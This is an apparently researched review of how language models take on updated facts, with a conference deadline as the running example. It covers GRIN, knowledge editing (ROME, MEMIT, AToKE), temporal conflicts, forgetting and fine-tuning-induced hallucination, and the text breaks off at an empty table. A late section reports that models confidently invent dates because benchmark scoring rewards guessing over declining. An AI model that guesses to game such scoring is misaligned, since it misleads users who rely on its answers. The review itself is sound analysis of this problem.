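Their method, GRIN, starts with ordinary fine-tuning on question-answer pairs. The model then writes more varied questions about each document, together with reference answers. For each question, it makes eight attempts without the document, and a program scores these attempts and the reference answer. An answer can earn up to 2 points, 1 of them for containing the key word or value exactly. The weight given to the reference answer $y^*$ is its score minus the average of all nine:

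$$A^* = R(y^*) - \frac{1}{9}\left(R(y^*) + \sum_{i=1}^{8} R(y_i)\right)$$

If the reference answer earns 2 points and all eight attempts earn nothing, $A^*$ is about 1.8, and training pushes the model strongly towards the reference answer. If six attempts earn 2 points and two earn nothing, $A^*$ is about 0.4. Once all eight are right, $A^*$ is zero and the model gets no further push on that question.

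They tested this on Qwen3, with 4 billion weights. One set of documents contained facts that were new to the model. The other contained rewritten encyclopaedia pages in which names, dates and numbers contradicted what the model already held. The table compares GRIN with Self-Tuning, the strongest of the earlier methods they tested:

| Questions | Self-Tuning | GRIN |
|---|---|---|
| New facts, one at a time | 54.5% | 52.5% |
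| New facts, several in one answer | 11.4% | 21.2% |
| New facts, with some inference | 7.1% | 31.7% |
| Replaced facts, one at a time | 35.1% | 54.6% |
| Replaced facts, with some inference | 30.5% | 42.4% |

The inference questions ask, for instance, how old someone was when they took a job, though the text gives only the years of their birth and appointment. The reward accounts for much of the gain, since continuing ordinary fine-tuning on the same generated questions scored only 9.3% on inference about new facts. Training the earlier methods for longer didn't close the gap on the replaced facts either.

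But GRIN still gets almost half of the simplest questions wrong. When Hou and colleagues sampled five answers to each question about a replaced fact, at least one answer contained the old value for 24% of the questions. They tested only one round of updates, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for a deadline that changes twice.

### Whether the answers were exact

None of the 2025 and 2026 methods has a separate score for dates, numbers or web addresses in its main results. GRIN rewards exact values in training, but another model grades its final test. Other models also grade the answers for *FineTuneBench*, Active Reading and DKL.

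A grader of this kind should accept "March 26th" for "26 March" and reject "25 March", so it suits dates reasonably well. It is riskier for URLs because it may overlook a missing hyphen. The larger problem with the evidence is that an overall score combines facts that vary widely in difficulty. The 91.3% in *SPA* could mean that the model gets about nine in ten dates right, or nearly all the names and far fewer of the dates.

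The invented people in *FineTuneBench* come closest to filling that gap, because half of the facts about them are numbers. GPT-4o mini got 89% of the reworded questions right, so even if all its mistakes were on numbers, it would still have got 78% of the numbers right. GPT-4o got only 19% of the questions right, so even if all its correct answers were numbers, it would still have missed more than 60% of the numbers.

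## Replacing an old value with a new one

When the organisers extend the deadline from 12 March to 26 March, a developer can fine-tune the model again on the new date. This adds the new date without removing the old one, so the model may give either when asked. In *FineTuneBench*, commercial fine-tuning services did worse at teaching models updated facts than new ones.

### Why the old date survives

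Before a model assigns probabilities, it computes a score $z_j$ for every token $j$ in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability. A training example in which "26" comes next pushes each score by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = y_j - p_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for "26" and 0 for every other token, and $p_j$ is the token's current probability. Suppose the model gives "12" a probability of 0.7 and "26" a probability of 0.1. The example pushes "12" down by 0.7 and "26" up by 0.9. After some repetition, "26" may have reached 0.95 and "12" may have fallen to 0.03, at which point the downward push on "12" is only 0.03. Training makes the old date less likely than the new one and then largely leaves it alone.

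Fine-tuning also does this mainly for questions worded like the training examples. If a question is worded differently, "12" may still have the higher score. The model that Hou and colleagues trained with GRIN also gave old values in some of its sampled answers.

The old value usually has an advantage because the model has seen it more often. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a model with a billion weights through pretraining and found that it recalled facts better the more often their two parts had appeared together, though it also forgot some facts it had seen more than a thousand times. This advantage can matter even when the new value is in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave models a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital. The more often the country appeared in the training data, the more likely the models were to give the memorised city instead of the one in the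 prompt. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that putting updated facts in the prompt sometimes lowered accuracy on harder problems that take several steps of reasoning.

### Office-holders and their successors

An outdated answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the newer fact or has it and still gives the older one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, separate the two cases by asking each question with and without a date. A model has a conflict over a fact if

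$$P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q) \quad \text{but} \quad P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) \gg P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c)$$

Here $q$ is a plain question such as "Who is the chief executive of this company?", and $c$ is a cue such as "As of 2024".

They collected from Wikidata 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, head coach or chairperson between 2010 and 2024. They tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, none trained to follow instructions, and compared the probabilities of the older and newer names instead of having the models write an answer. For each model, they excluded the records for which the newer name was improbable even with a date. Conflicts made up 4.1% of the remaining records for the smallest model and 10.3% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

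Starting the question with a date, such as "In 2024:", made the newer name more likely in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. Telling the model to give the most up-to-date fact did so in only 15% to 42%. A developer who wants the new deadline would therefore do better to have the program add today's date to each question, which takes almost no effort.

The 61% to 81% is less impressive than it looks, because a record counts as a conflict only if one way of writing the date already brings out the newer name. The figure measures how often a second way works too. It also covers few of the outdated answers. Llama gave the older name the higher probability for about 4,700 records, more than half of the total, but only 596 of these counted as conflicts. In most of the others, the newer name was missing or too weak for a date to help. Some of the 4,700 must be guesses, since a model that knew neither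 name would choose the older one about half the time.

When an older and a newer name conflict, models often seem to favour them almost equally. Hossain and colleagues shifted the models' internal activations in the direction a date usually moves them, which switched 29% to 62% of answers to the newer name. A shift of the same size in a random direction still switched 18% to 31%.

They suspect that a model favours the older name because it has seen that name more often, but they tested this only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model would write the newer name. When the models wrote freely, they often produced definitions or other text without a name, and neither the dates nor the pushes consistently got them to write the newer one.

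### Teaching a model when a fact holds

A date in the question helps only if the model has linked each value to the time when it was correct. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, tried to teach a model this link directly. In their example, a user who prefers Boston later switches to Seattle. If the question is about a moment before the switch, the right answer is "Boston", and from then on it is "Seattle". The October 2026 experiment worked as follows:

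1. Each training run used 140 dated facts about invented people and events, with 25 changes from an old value to a new one.
2. A clock turned the time of each question into 31 numbers: sines and cosines on 15 scales, from two seconds to a week, and a logarithm. The question itself contained no date.
3. At every layer but the last of a frozen model with 3 billion weights, these numbers scaled and shifted the activations. A LoRA adapter stored the facts.
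4. Training rewarded the value that was correct at the time of the question. An extra term in the loss required the old value to be clearly more probable before the change and the new one after it.
5. Training left out every moment at which the relevant fact was between five and nine days old. The test then asked about facts that were exactly seven days old.

The third step uses scaling because the model needs the time elapsed since a fact was written, which is a difference between two times. Products of sines and cosines can provide this difference, since $\sin(a-b) = \sin a \cos b - \cos a \sin b$. Siavoshian and colleagues also trained a version in which the clock only shifted the activations.

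The test had 62 pairs of questions, one before a change and one after it, and a pair counted only if both answers were right:

| System | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| Adapter, clock scales and shifts | 0 of 62 |
| Adapter, clock only shifts | 0 of 62 |
| Full dated history in the prompt | 59 of 62 |
| Retrieval of four dated records | 62 of 62 |

The prompts for the last two systems included the date of the question, and a program had already removed every record written after that date. In an earlier comparison that only checked whether the answer contained the right value, this filter raised the share of pairs answered correctly from 9% to 88% for retrieval and from 25% to 89% for the full history. Much of the success therefore comes from comparing dates in ordinary code, which is possible only when the facts are stored in dated records.

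The adapters could store facts, so their failure had another cause. In an earlier test, an adapter recalled 92 of 100 facts with only the question in the prompt. Each of those questions had one answer, so the adapter only had to link the question to the value. When a preference changes, the same question has two correct answers, depending on the time. The adapter then has to store when the change happened and determine whether the question falls before or after it.

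The adapters partly managed this at times that had been in the training data. In one earlier experiment with 100 changes, the new value was more probable than the old one in 94.8% of cases after the change, and the old value was more probable in 99% of cases before it. When the adapters had to write their answers at trained times, the share of pairs with both values right ranged from 0% to 64% between runs. They probably learned which answer went with particular clock readings but not the rule that connects them. Each run had only 25 changes, so they had few examples to learn the rule from.

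The zero result depends somewhat on strict marking. Eleven of the 62 pairs contained the right values for both adapters, but an AI reviewer that didn't know which system had written the answers rejected them all. Siavoshian and colleagues explain that such answers can include the right value alongside a claim not to know it, conflicting versions or a reference to somebody else.

The experiment also used only one small model, tested at one age over three training runs. The adapters received another code that training had linked to the order of the facts, and holding it fixed in the test may have impaired their answers. The clock was also unusual because it used unlabelled numbers, which don't appear in pretraining as written dates do. The experiment is good evidence that a model can store a value without learning when it holds, but training with dates in words could still work.

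### Editing the weights directly

Another approach skips gradual training and calculates a change to the weights for one fact. ROME, the best-known method, treats a weight matrix $W$ in an MLP layer as a lookup table. A vector $k$ that represents the subject goes in, and a vector that leads to the answer comes out. ROME finds an output $v^*$ that makes the new answer probable, then calculates a small change to the matrix so that

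$$(W + \Delta)\,k = v^*$$

ROME's change $\Delta$ has rank one, the lowest rank a LoRA adapter can have. Its successor, MEMIT, inserts many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

*History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces AToKE, a benchmark that tests what such edits do to facts that change over time. It contains 8,820 chains of dated facts, such as the successive heads of a government or the clubs a footballer played for. After an edit, the model has to give both the new fact and the old one. Some questions name the period in full, and others use words such as "current" or "previous".

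On GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, ROME and MEMIT both got the new fact right more than 99% of the time when the question named the period, and more than 92% of the time when the question was also reworded. But they got the old fact right for its own period only about 2% of the time. After several edits in a row, they got less than 0.3% of the earlier facts right. Fine-tuning with a cap on how far the weights could move got 6% of the new facts right and almost none of the old ones.

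Yin and colleagues improved on this with METO, which edits the old and new facts into the model together, each with its time period. The score for old facts rose to 20% with ROME and 30% with MEMIT when the question included the period.

A model edited to give a new deadline still retains the old one, 12 March. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) trained a reusable prompt to recover the facts that models held before an edit. The prompt, made of learned vectors, recovered 80% of facts it had not been trained on, and a version in ordinary text recovered 49%. Old answers can also return without a specially trained prompt. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes an edited model that went back to its original answer about the US president when the prompt also asked whether Joe Biden held the office. An author who writes "Is the deadline still 12 March?" adds the same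 kind of context.

Later fine-tuning can also undo edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) made 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with a method called AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated data. In the worst case, the edits' success rate fell from 93% to 50%. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found that edited facts were more easily lost than facts from pretraining. A developer who edits in a new deadline and later fine-tunes the model for another purpose would have to check that the model still gives the new deadline.

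### Training on the old and new values together

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, September 2026) reports the best result for training. Its fine-tuned model correctly answered 98.2% of AToKE's questions about single changes, including questions about the old facts.

The first stage is continued pretraining. The training data for each of 8,819 changes began with four sentences. Two gave the new fact, with and without its time period, and two gave the old fact, one with its time period and one with the word "previously". A language model paraphrased each sentence ten times and wrote a question and answer for each original and paraphrase, which produced 88 short texts per change, half of them about the new value.

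The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same question and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Here the better answer is the reference answer, and the worse one is whatever the model produced after the first stage. But 85.2% of the model's answers were already right and differed from the reference only in style, such as length or phrasing. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of these correct answers along with the wrong ones.

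Yamamoto and Kawahara reverse the direction of training on the pairs that differ only in style and give them a smaller weight:

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of pairs in which the model's answer is wrong. With $p = 0.148$, the weight is about 0.174. Among 1,000 pairs, 148 push the model towards the style of the reference answers with a weight of 1, and 852 push it away with a weight of 0.174, so the total weight in each direction is 148. The effects on style cancel, at least at the start of training, and the correction of wrong facts remains.

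The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights:

| Training | New fact, period named | New fact, no period | Old fact, period named | Old fact, "previously" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 1.1% | 17.9% | 11.5% |
| Continued pretraining | 90.5% | 88.0% | 78.2% | 97.4% |
| The same, then ordinary DPO | 60.8% | 63.3% | 82.3% | 88.7% |
| The same, then style-debiased DPO | 98.5% | 98.9% | 95.4% | 99.8% |

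Continued pretraining accounted for most of the performance, averaging 88.5%. The full method averaged 89.0% on Qwen3 and 91.6% on a smaller Gemma model. These results show that a model can store two values for the same question in its weights and return the right one, which the adapters in *Engram Injection* could not do.

The AToKE questions were easier, though, because they give the whole period, as in "From 1974 to 1976", and the training texts give the same period beside the same club. The model can match the years without working out whether a date falls between them. A question about 1975 would have been closer to what Siavoshian and colleagues asked. The test questions also came from the same templates as the training texts, although only 3.5% were identical to a training question and leaving those out made no real difference.

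Little replacement took place either. Before training, Llama gave the old fact for its period only 17.9% of the time, so for most changes it had no firmly learned old value to replace. Yamamoto and Kawahara taught the model both values at once, each labelled with its time. A developer who has already trained a model on "The deadline is 12 March", with nothing to mark it as temporary, has a harder task.

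Each fact in this test also changed only once, in a single round of training. Half of the sentences that give the new value have no time label, so if the organisers moved the deadline again, dozens of training texts saying "The deadline is 26 March" would become false. The developer would have to rewrite them with "previously" and train again. AToKE includes a version in which facts change several times, but Yamamoto and Kawahara report results only for single changes.

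The values were names, and the language model grading the answers accepted any that contained the right name and didn't contradict it. This rule favoured the trained model, which wrote more than 1,000 words in 18% of its answers, mostly by repeating the same sentence or two. Training also lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 77% to 47%.

The Qwen3 model's errors suggest that a model may give the answer to a different case, not just an outdated answer. On questions about a new fact with its period, the second stage made 1,001 previously correct answers wrong. Only 5% of these wrong answers gave the old value for the same person, while 72% gave the answer to another case in the training data. A model trained on a calendar of similar conferences might likewise answer with another conference's deadline.

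Despite these limits, the result suggests that training texts should put a date on every value, include the old value and mark it as past. For a deadline that moves once, this would probably work much better than training on the new date alone.

### What year the model takes it to be

A model's answer to "When are submissions due?" depends on what year it takes it to be, because the question is about this year's deadline. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured what year models take it to be by asking them directly and by having them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" to find the first year for which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". In 13 models with no training after pretraining, the year in which the verb changed was, on average, within 10 months of the end of the training data.

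The year a model gives when asked and the year its verb tenses imply respond differently to updates. Van Adrichem and colleagues took a small model trained to use a date in its instructions and tested it with 351 different years, one at a time. When asked, the model gave the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5, a newer and larger model with 27 billion weights, always gave the stated year, and its tenses matched it 53% of the time.

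Changing a model's weights didn't reliably update both the year it named and the tenses it used. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on data in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount. All eight then named the intended year or an adjacent one, but only one also changed tense at exactly the right year. Editing the weights with ROME changed the year the model named, and editing them with MEMIT changed its tenses, but neither method changed both.

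A model could therefore give the correct date, April 2027, and still write about March 2027 as the future. The experiments don't show whether this also leads it to give last year's deadline. The results on office-holders suggest that a date in the prompt helps a model choose the right answer, even though it has only a weak effect on tense.

### Detecting outdated answers

A program that could tell which answers were out of date could look up only those. The model's confidence is a poor guide, because it can be as high for an old fact as for a current one. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested this on 3,511 questions about offices and ownership. They scored each method by how often it ranked a changed fact as more likely to be outdated than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods based on confidence,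 consistency or signs of a wrong answer averaged between 0.49 and 0.56.

A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations did much better. It was trained on facts known to have changed or stayed the same since each model's cutoff, and it scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on facts it had not seen. It relied on more than how often an office changes hands. On facts with at least one earlier change, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.71 for a formula based only on how often the holder had changed.

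In a simulation where a program could look up the answers to 20% of the questions, the classifier caught 63% of the outdated answers and the formula caught 49%. The formula doesn't need access to the model's activations, and a developer who works with yearly deadlines already knows that those deadlines change.

Hossain and colleagues had much less success when they trained a classifier to find their conflicts, scoring between 0.47 and 0.66, which is close to chance. Elbadry and colleagues looked for facts that had changed after the cutoff, so the model had normally seen only the old value, whereas Hossain and colleagues looked for cases in which the model had learned both values and favoured the older one. A model fine-tuned on the new deadline is in the second situation, where detection hardly works.

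## Forgotten facts and invented answers after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a new deadline changes weights that other answers depend on, so the model may no longer give other dates correctly, even though those dates haven't changed. It may also become more likely to invent a date for a conference it has never learned about.

### Twenty facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model retains earlier facts as it learns new ones. They used invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They trained a LoRA adapter for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on one fact, merged the adapter into the model, then trained a new adapter on the next fact. They repeated this until they had added twenty facts, without returning to earlier ones.

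They compared two kinds of training data. The repeated statements gave the same sentence many times in two fixed formats. The varied examples were 24 different texts about the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and practical consequences. The test questions were new, and an answer counted only if it gave exactly the requested value or conclusion.

After fine-tuning on the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first 19, and the model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

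Varied examples also help a model use a fact straight after learning it, so the obvious explanation is that they store each fact more firmly. To check this, O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on one fact and then on ten others, and chose the type of data separately for the first fact and the later ones. They did this for 24 different first facts. Here is the share of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly at the end:

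| Data for the first fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The data for the first fact made no clear difference, while the data for the later facts changed the result by about 38 points. So a developer can't protect a deadline by taking special care when training the model on it, because whether the model keeps the deadline depends on how the developer words all the later updates.

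Variety may not fully explain the reduced forgetting. Training steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this, so repeated statements might also have caused less forgetting if the weight changes had been smaller.

Other remedies did less well. One penalised each new adapter for acting on the same directions in the model's activations as earlier adapters. This cut the overlap between adapters by more than half, but accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. The overlap had been under 1% to begin with, so there was little to reduce. Another method trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had the fact in its prompt. With the same varied prompts, 13% to 31% of answers about earlier facts stayed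 correct. The method worked better when the model practised on its own answers than on answers the copy had written in advance.

### What remains of a forgotten fact

In 54 cases, across three runs with repeated statements, the model ended up failing every question about a fact. O'Neill and colleagues then checked how probable the model found a sentence stating that fact. They measured how much of the original gain was left:

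$$R = \frac{\log p_{\text{end}} - \log p_{\text{before}}}{\log p_{\text{after}} - \log p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ is the sentence's probability in the original model, $p_{\text{after}}$ is its probability just after training on the fact, and $p_{\text{end}}$ is its probability after training on all twenty. The median $R$ was 0.69.

The 69% is a share of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If training had raised the probability of a value from one in a million to one in two, keeping 69% of that gain would leave it at just under 1%. That is thousands of times higher than before training, but still far too low for the model to output the value.

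More than two-thirds of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact the model had learned later. A model fine-tuned on a calendar of deadlines would probably answer a question about one conference with the date of another that the developer updated more recently. Yamamoto and Kawahara's Qwen3 model made a similar mistake when it answered with other cases from its training data.

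O'Neill and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still stores the fact but can no longer retrieve it. They admit that the evidence is indirect. It relies on one sentence per fact, and they did not show that anyone could recover the answer from the model.

After the model was fine-tuned on twenty facts with varied examples, its average score on 100 unrelated tasks, mostly school mathematics and general knowledge, also fell from 81% to 62%. Its accuracy at using a new fact from its prompt fell from 83% to 74%. Twenty updates is very few for this much harm, since a conference calendar could easily need more than that in a month.

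### The early collapse, and replaying old data

Fine-tuning can damage a model's recall of old facts before it teaches the model new ones. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small model, which had learned about one group of invented people, on a second group. Its performance on the first group collapsed within the first few hundred steps. It had learned very little about the second group by then, and needed longer training to do so. The collapse was worse when the second group was larger.

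They trace part of the problem to overconfidence. As soon as the model learned facts about individual people, it also began to make confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen, though it was less confident about them than about people it had seen. Early in fine-tuning, the model corrects these predictions, and the large corrections damage the facts it had already stored.

The damage seems to occur in the MLP layers. The model's attention patterns stayed stable during fine-tuning, and a toy network with a single MLP layer and no attention collapsed in much the same way. If an MLP layer works roughly as a lookup table, as ROME's designers assume, fine-tuning is corrupting old entries when it adds new ones.

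The standard remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old training data into the new. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, replay didn't prevent the initial collapse, but it helped the model recover old facts, so it had lost fewer by the end. A developer who uses replay but stops after a short update could still end up with a model that hasn't recovered those facts. Replay has also helped only partly with document identifiers.

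Models forget even when the training facts are not entirely new to them. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on facts the models already sometimes got right, then retested them on other facts they had always got right. Qwen2 (7 billion weights) still got 79% of those right every time, but for 9% its most probable answer was now never correct. For Llama 3 (8 billion weights), the figures were 86% and 1%. Some of this decline is chance, because each test used randomly chosen example questions in the prompt, but retesting an unchanged model suggested that fine-tuning caused much of it.

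In a second round of training, Li and colleagues mixed in a fresh sample of well-known facts on every pass, at a ratio of 0.2. They report that the model kept its accuracy on what it had already mastered. They had also lowered the learning rate, so the mixed-in facts may not be the only reason.

Replay has an extra cost when facts change, because somebody has to check every old example against the current dates first.

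### Learning unknown facts

A model that has forgotten a deadline looks much like one that invents deadlines, since both give a wrong date. The best-known evidence that fine-tuning on new facts causes hallucinations has this ambiguity. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured hallucination by counting wrong answers on a test where the model was expected to answer every question.

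They first had to find out what the model knew. They took short factual questions based on Wikidata and put each to PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is now several generations old. They asked each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which made 170 answers per question. These divided the questions into four groups:

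| Group | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right every time | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right sometimes | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Right sometimes | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The test questions labelled unknown do seem to be unknown to the model, which never got more than 3.2% of them right, whatever it was fine-tuned on.

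Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes, by which time it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, its test accuracy fell, in close to a straight line:

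$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

The two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the version with half unknown facts, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

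When every training example was unknown, the damage was far greater than four points and extended to facts the model had reliably recalled. Accuracy on the highly known questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Unknown facts also harmed answers to kinds of question that were not in the training data, so teaching the model where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming a company's founder.

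Stopping at the peak avoided nearly all of this, and the model did about as well as one trained without the unknown examples. This helps a developer who is fine-tuning for a style or a skill and whose data happens to include some unfamiliar facts. It doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn a new deadline, because at the peak the model has learned few of the new facts, and training it long enough to learn the deadline also causes the harm.

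Gekhman and colleagues had more success when they replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". With half the examples relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong. The model that always answered got 43% right and 57% wrong. Extra training also stopped lowering accuracy on the questions the model answered. This is a better result for someone who needs a paper submission deadline, because a wrong date would do them more harm than no answer.

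Relabelling means the model doesn't learn those facts. A developer could instead try keeping the real deadlines and adding questions about conferences that haven't announced theirs, with answers stating that the date isn't known yet. Gekhman and colleagues did not test this mixture, and they tested only one model, partly because sorting the facts required generating more than 15 million answers.

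### Which new facts do the most harm

The share of unfamiliar facts is a poor guide to the damage fine-tuning does. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion weights, about 2,000 of these people through continued pretraining, and kept half of that group for the test. The model first saw the remaining 1,000 of the 3,000 during fine-tuning, which made three passes over question-answer pairs.

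In one experiment, the training questions about one type of fact, such as universities, were all about unknown people, while the questions about the other three types were about known people. The model's accuracy on universities it had previously learned was less than half of what it was after training on known people only. Its answers about the other types and about real-world trivia also got worse, though by less.

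Dang and colleagues then made only some of the university questions unfamiliar. When they kept the familiar questions as well, accuracy fell slowly until most were unfamiliar, then dropped steeply. Even a few unfamiliar questions severely reduced accuracy when they removed the familiar ones. The same amount of new material does more harm when every fact of that type is new than when it is mixed with facts the model already has.

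Fine-tuning on a batch of newly announced deadlines is risky because every answer is new to the model. An easy precaution would be to add deadlines the model already gives correctly, such as well-known ones from past years, with the year stated.

The damage also occurred after only three passes, when Gekhman and colleagues' model was still improving. The models and data differ too much to explain the difference in timing. Facts learned in continued pretraining may be more fragile than those learned in the original pretraining, in which case the model would lose a developer's own earlier updates first.

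The paper's explanation is that, after training on unknown people, the model attended less to the person's name when it began its answer. It hallucinated more where this drop was larger. Attention may drop because, as in early pretraining, the name doesn't help the model predict the university until the model has linked the two.

Dang and colleagues tested whether the change in attention causes the errors by adding a term to the loss that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it was before fine-tuning. This substantially reduced the damage to the affected type of fact and to trivia. On the trivia questions, however, accuracy improved even though attention to the name fell further than it did without the extra term. They say that the constraint also blocks a helpful rise in attention that normally comes from training on known facts. Even so, the result doesn't fit the simple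 explanation that less attention to the name leads to more errors. It is also hard to reconcile with the stable attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues found in a much smaller model. Both kinds of damage may occur, but nobody has measured in what proportions.

Their remedy, KnownPatch, is a kind of replay in which the model trains on unknown facts first and finishes with a batch of known ones. When that batch made up 20% of the data, the model answered the test questions almost as accurately as one trained only on known facts, and a batch of 5% also helped a good deal. Shuffling the same known facts in among the unknown ones helped less. KnownPatch even protected types of fact that the final batch left out, so it does more than refresh particular answers.

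The main results for KnownPatch measure older knowledge, not how many of the new facts the model kept. Xu and colleagues trained on their most important web pages last, so a developer who instead ends with old facts to protect them may lose some of the new ones.

Dang and colleagues also looked at how the damage spreads from one task to another. They wrote variants of their reasoning tasks that changed the wording, the meaning or both, and compared the falls in accuracy after training on the original task with unknown people:

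| Wording of the test task | Meaning | Tokens in common | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different | Same | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different | Different | 52% | 5.9% |

Fine-tuning reduced performance far more on a task that was worded like the new training data but had a different meaning than on one that had the same meaning but different wording. Questions about conference deadlines are nearly identical apart from the conference name, so training on new ones is likely to harm the model's answers to the old ones most.

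This might also explain part of what O'Neill and colleagues found, though neither paper tests that explanation. Their repeated statements came in two fixed formats, so with each new fact the model may have learned to respond to a familiar-looking prompt with the newest content.

### Why a model guesses a date

Even a model that fine-tuning hasn't damaged tends to invent a date when it hasn't learned the right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

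Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to produce text like its training data. Kalai and colleagues derive a bound on its errors by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the sorting if a program accepts a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The two error rates are then related by

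$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the probability that the model produces a false statement. On the right, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is its error rate at sorting an even mix of true and false statements. $|V|$ is the number of plausible true statements, and $|E|$ is the number of plausible false ones. $\delta$ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, and should be small after pretraining.

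If the model has never seen somebody's birthday, it can sort true dates from false ones no better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is about 1/2. There is one true date and 364 false ones, so with $\delta$ near zero the model will be wrong at least $1 - 1/364$ of the time, or 99.7%, the same rate as guessing at random.

Models have almost as much trouble with facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A small conference's extended deadline, for example, may appear on only one page.

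The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a false birthday, but it would be a very poor model of its training text. Developers can train a model to decline to answer after pretraining, and the second half of the argument is about why they haven't done so more thoroughly.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and declining earns none. Picking a day in March at random is right once in 31 times, and that is still better than zero. If a wrong answer cost a point, the average would be

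$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

and guessing would pay only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring in this direction. They think that adding more specialised tests of hallucination won't be enough while the tests that decide a model's reputation still reward guesses. This part is an argument about incentives and not an experiment, but it is hard to see why a developer who optimises for such tests would end up with a model that declines.

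Fine-tuning only on questions that have answers creates the same pressure on a small scale. It probably did so in the *FineTuneBench* models that gave a temperature for a baseball game in 2030.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience that penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero.

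The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. As *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* defines it, this is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't correct, including refusals:

$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{declined}}$$

It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. The figures for leading models in late 2026 vary widely. Those for the two OpenAI models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

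| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
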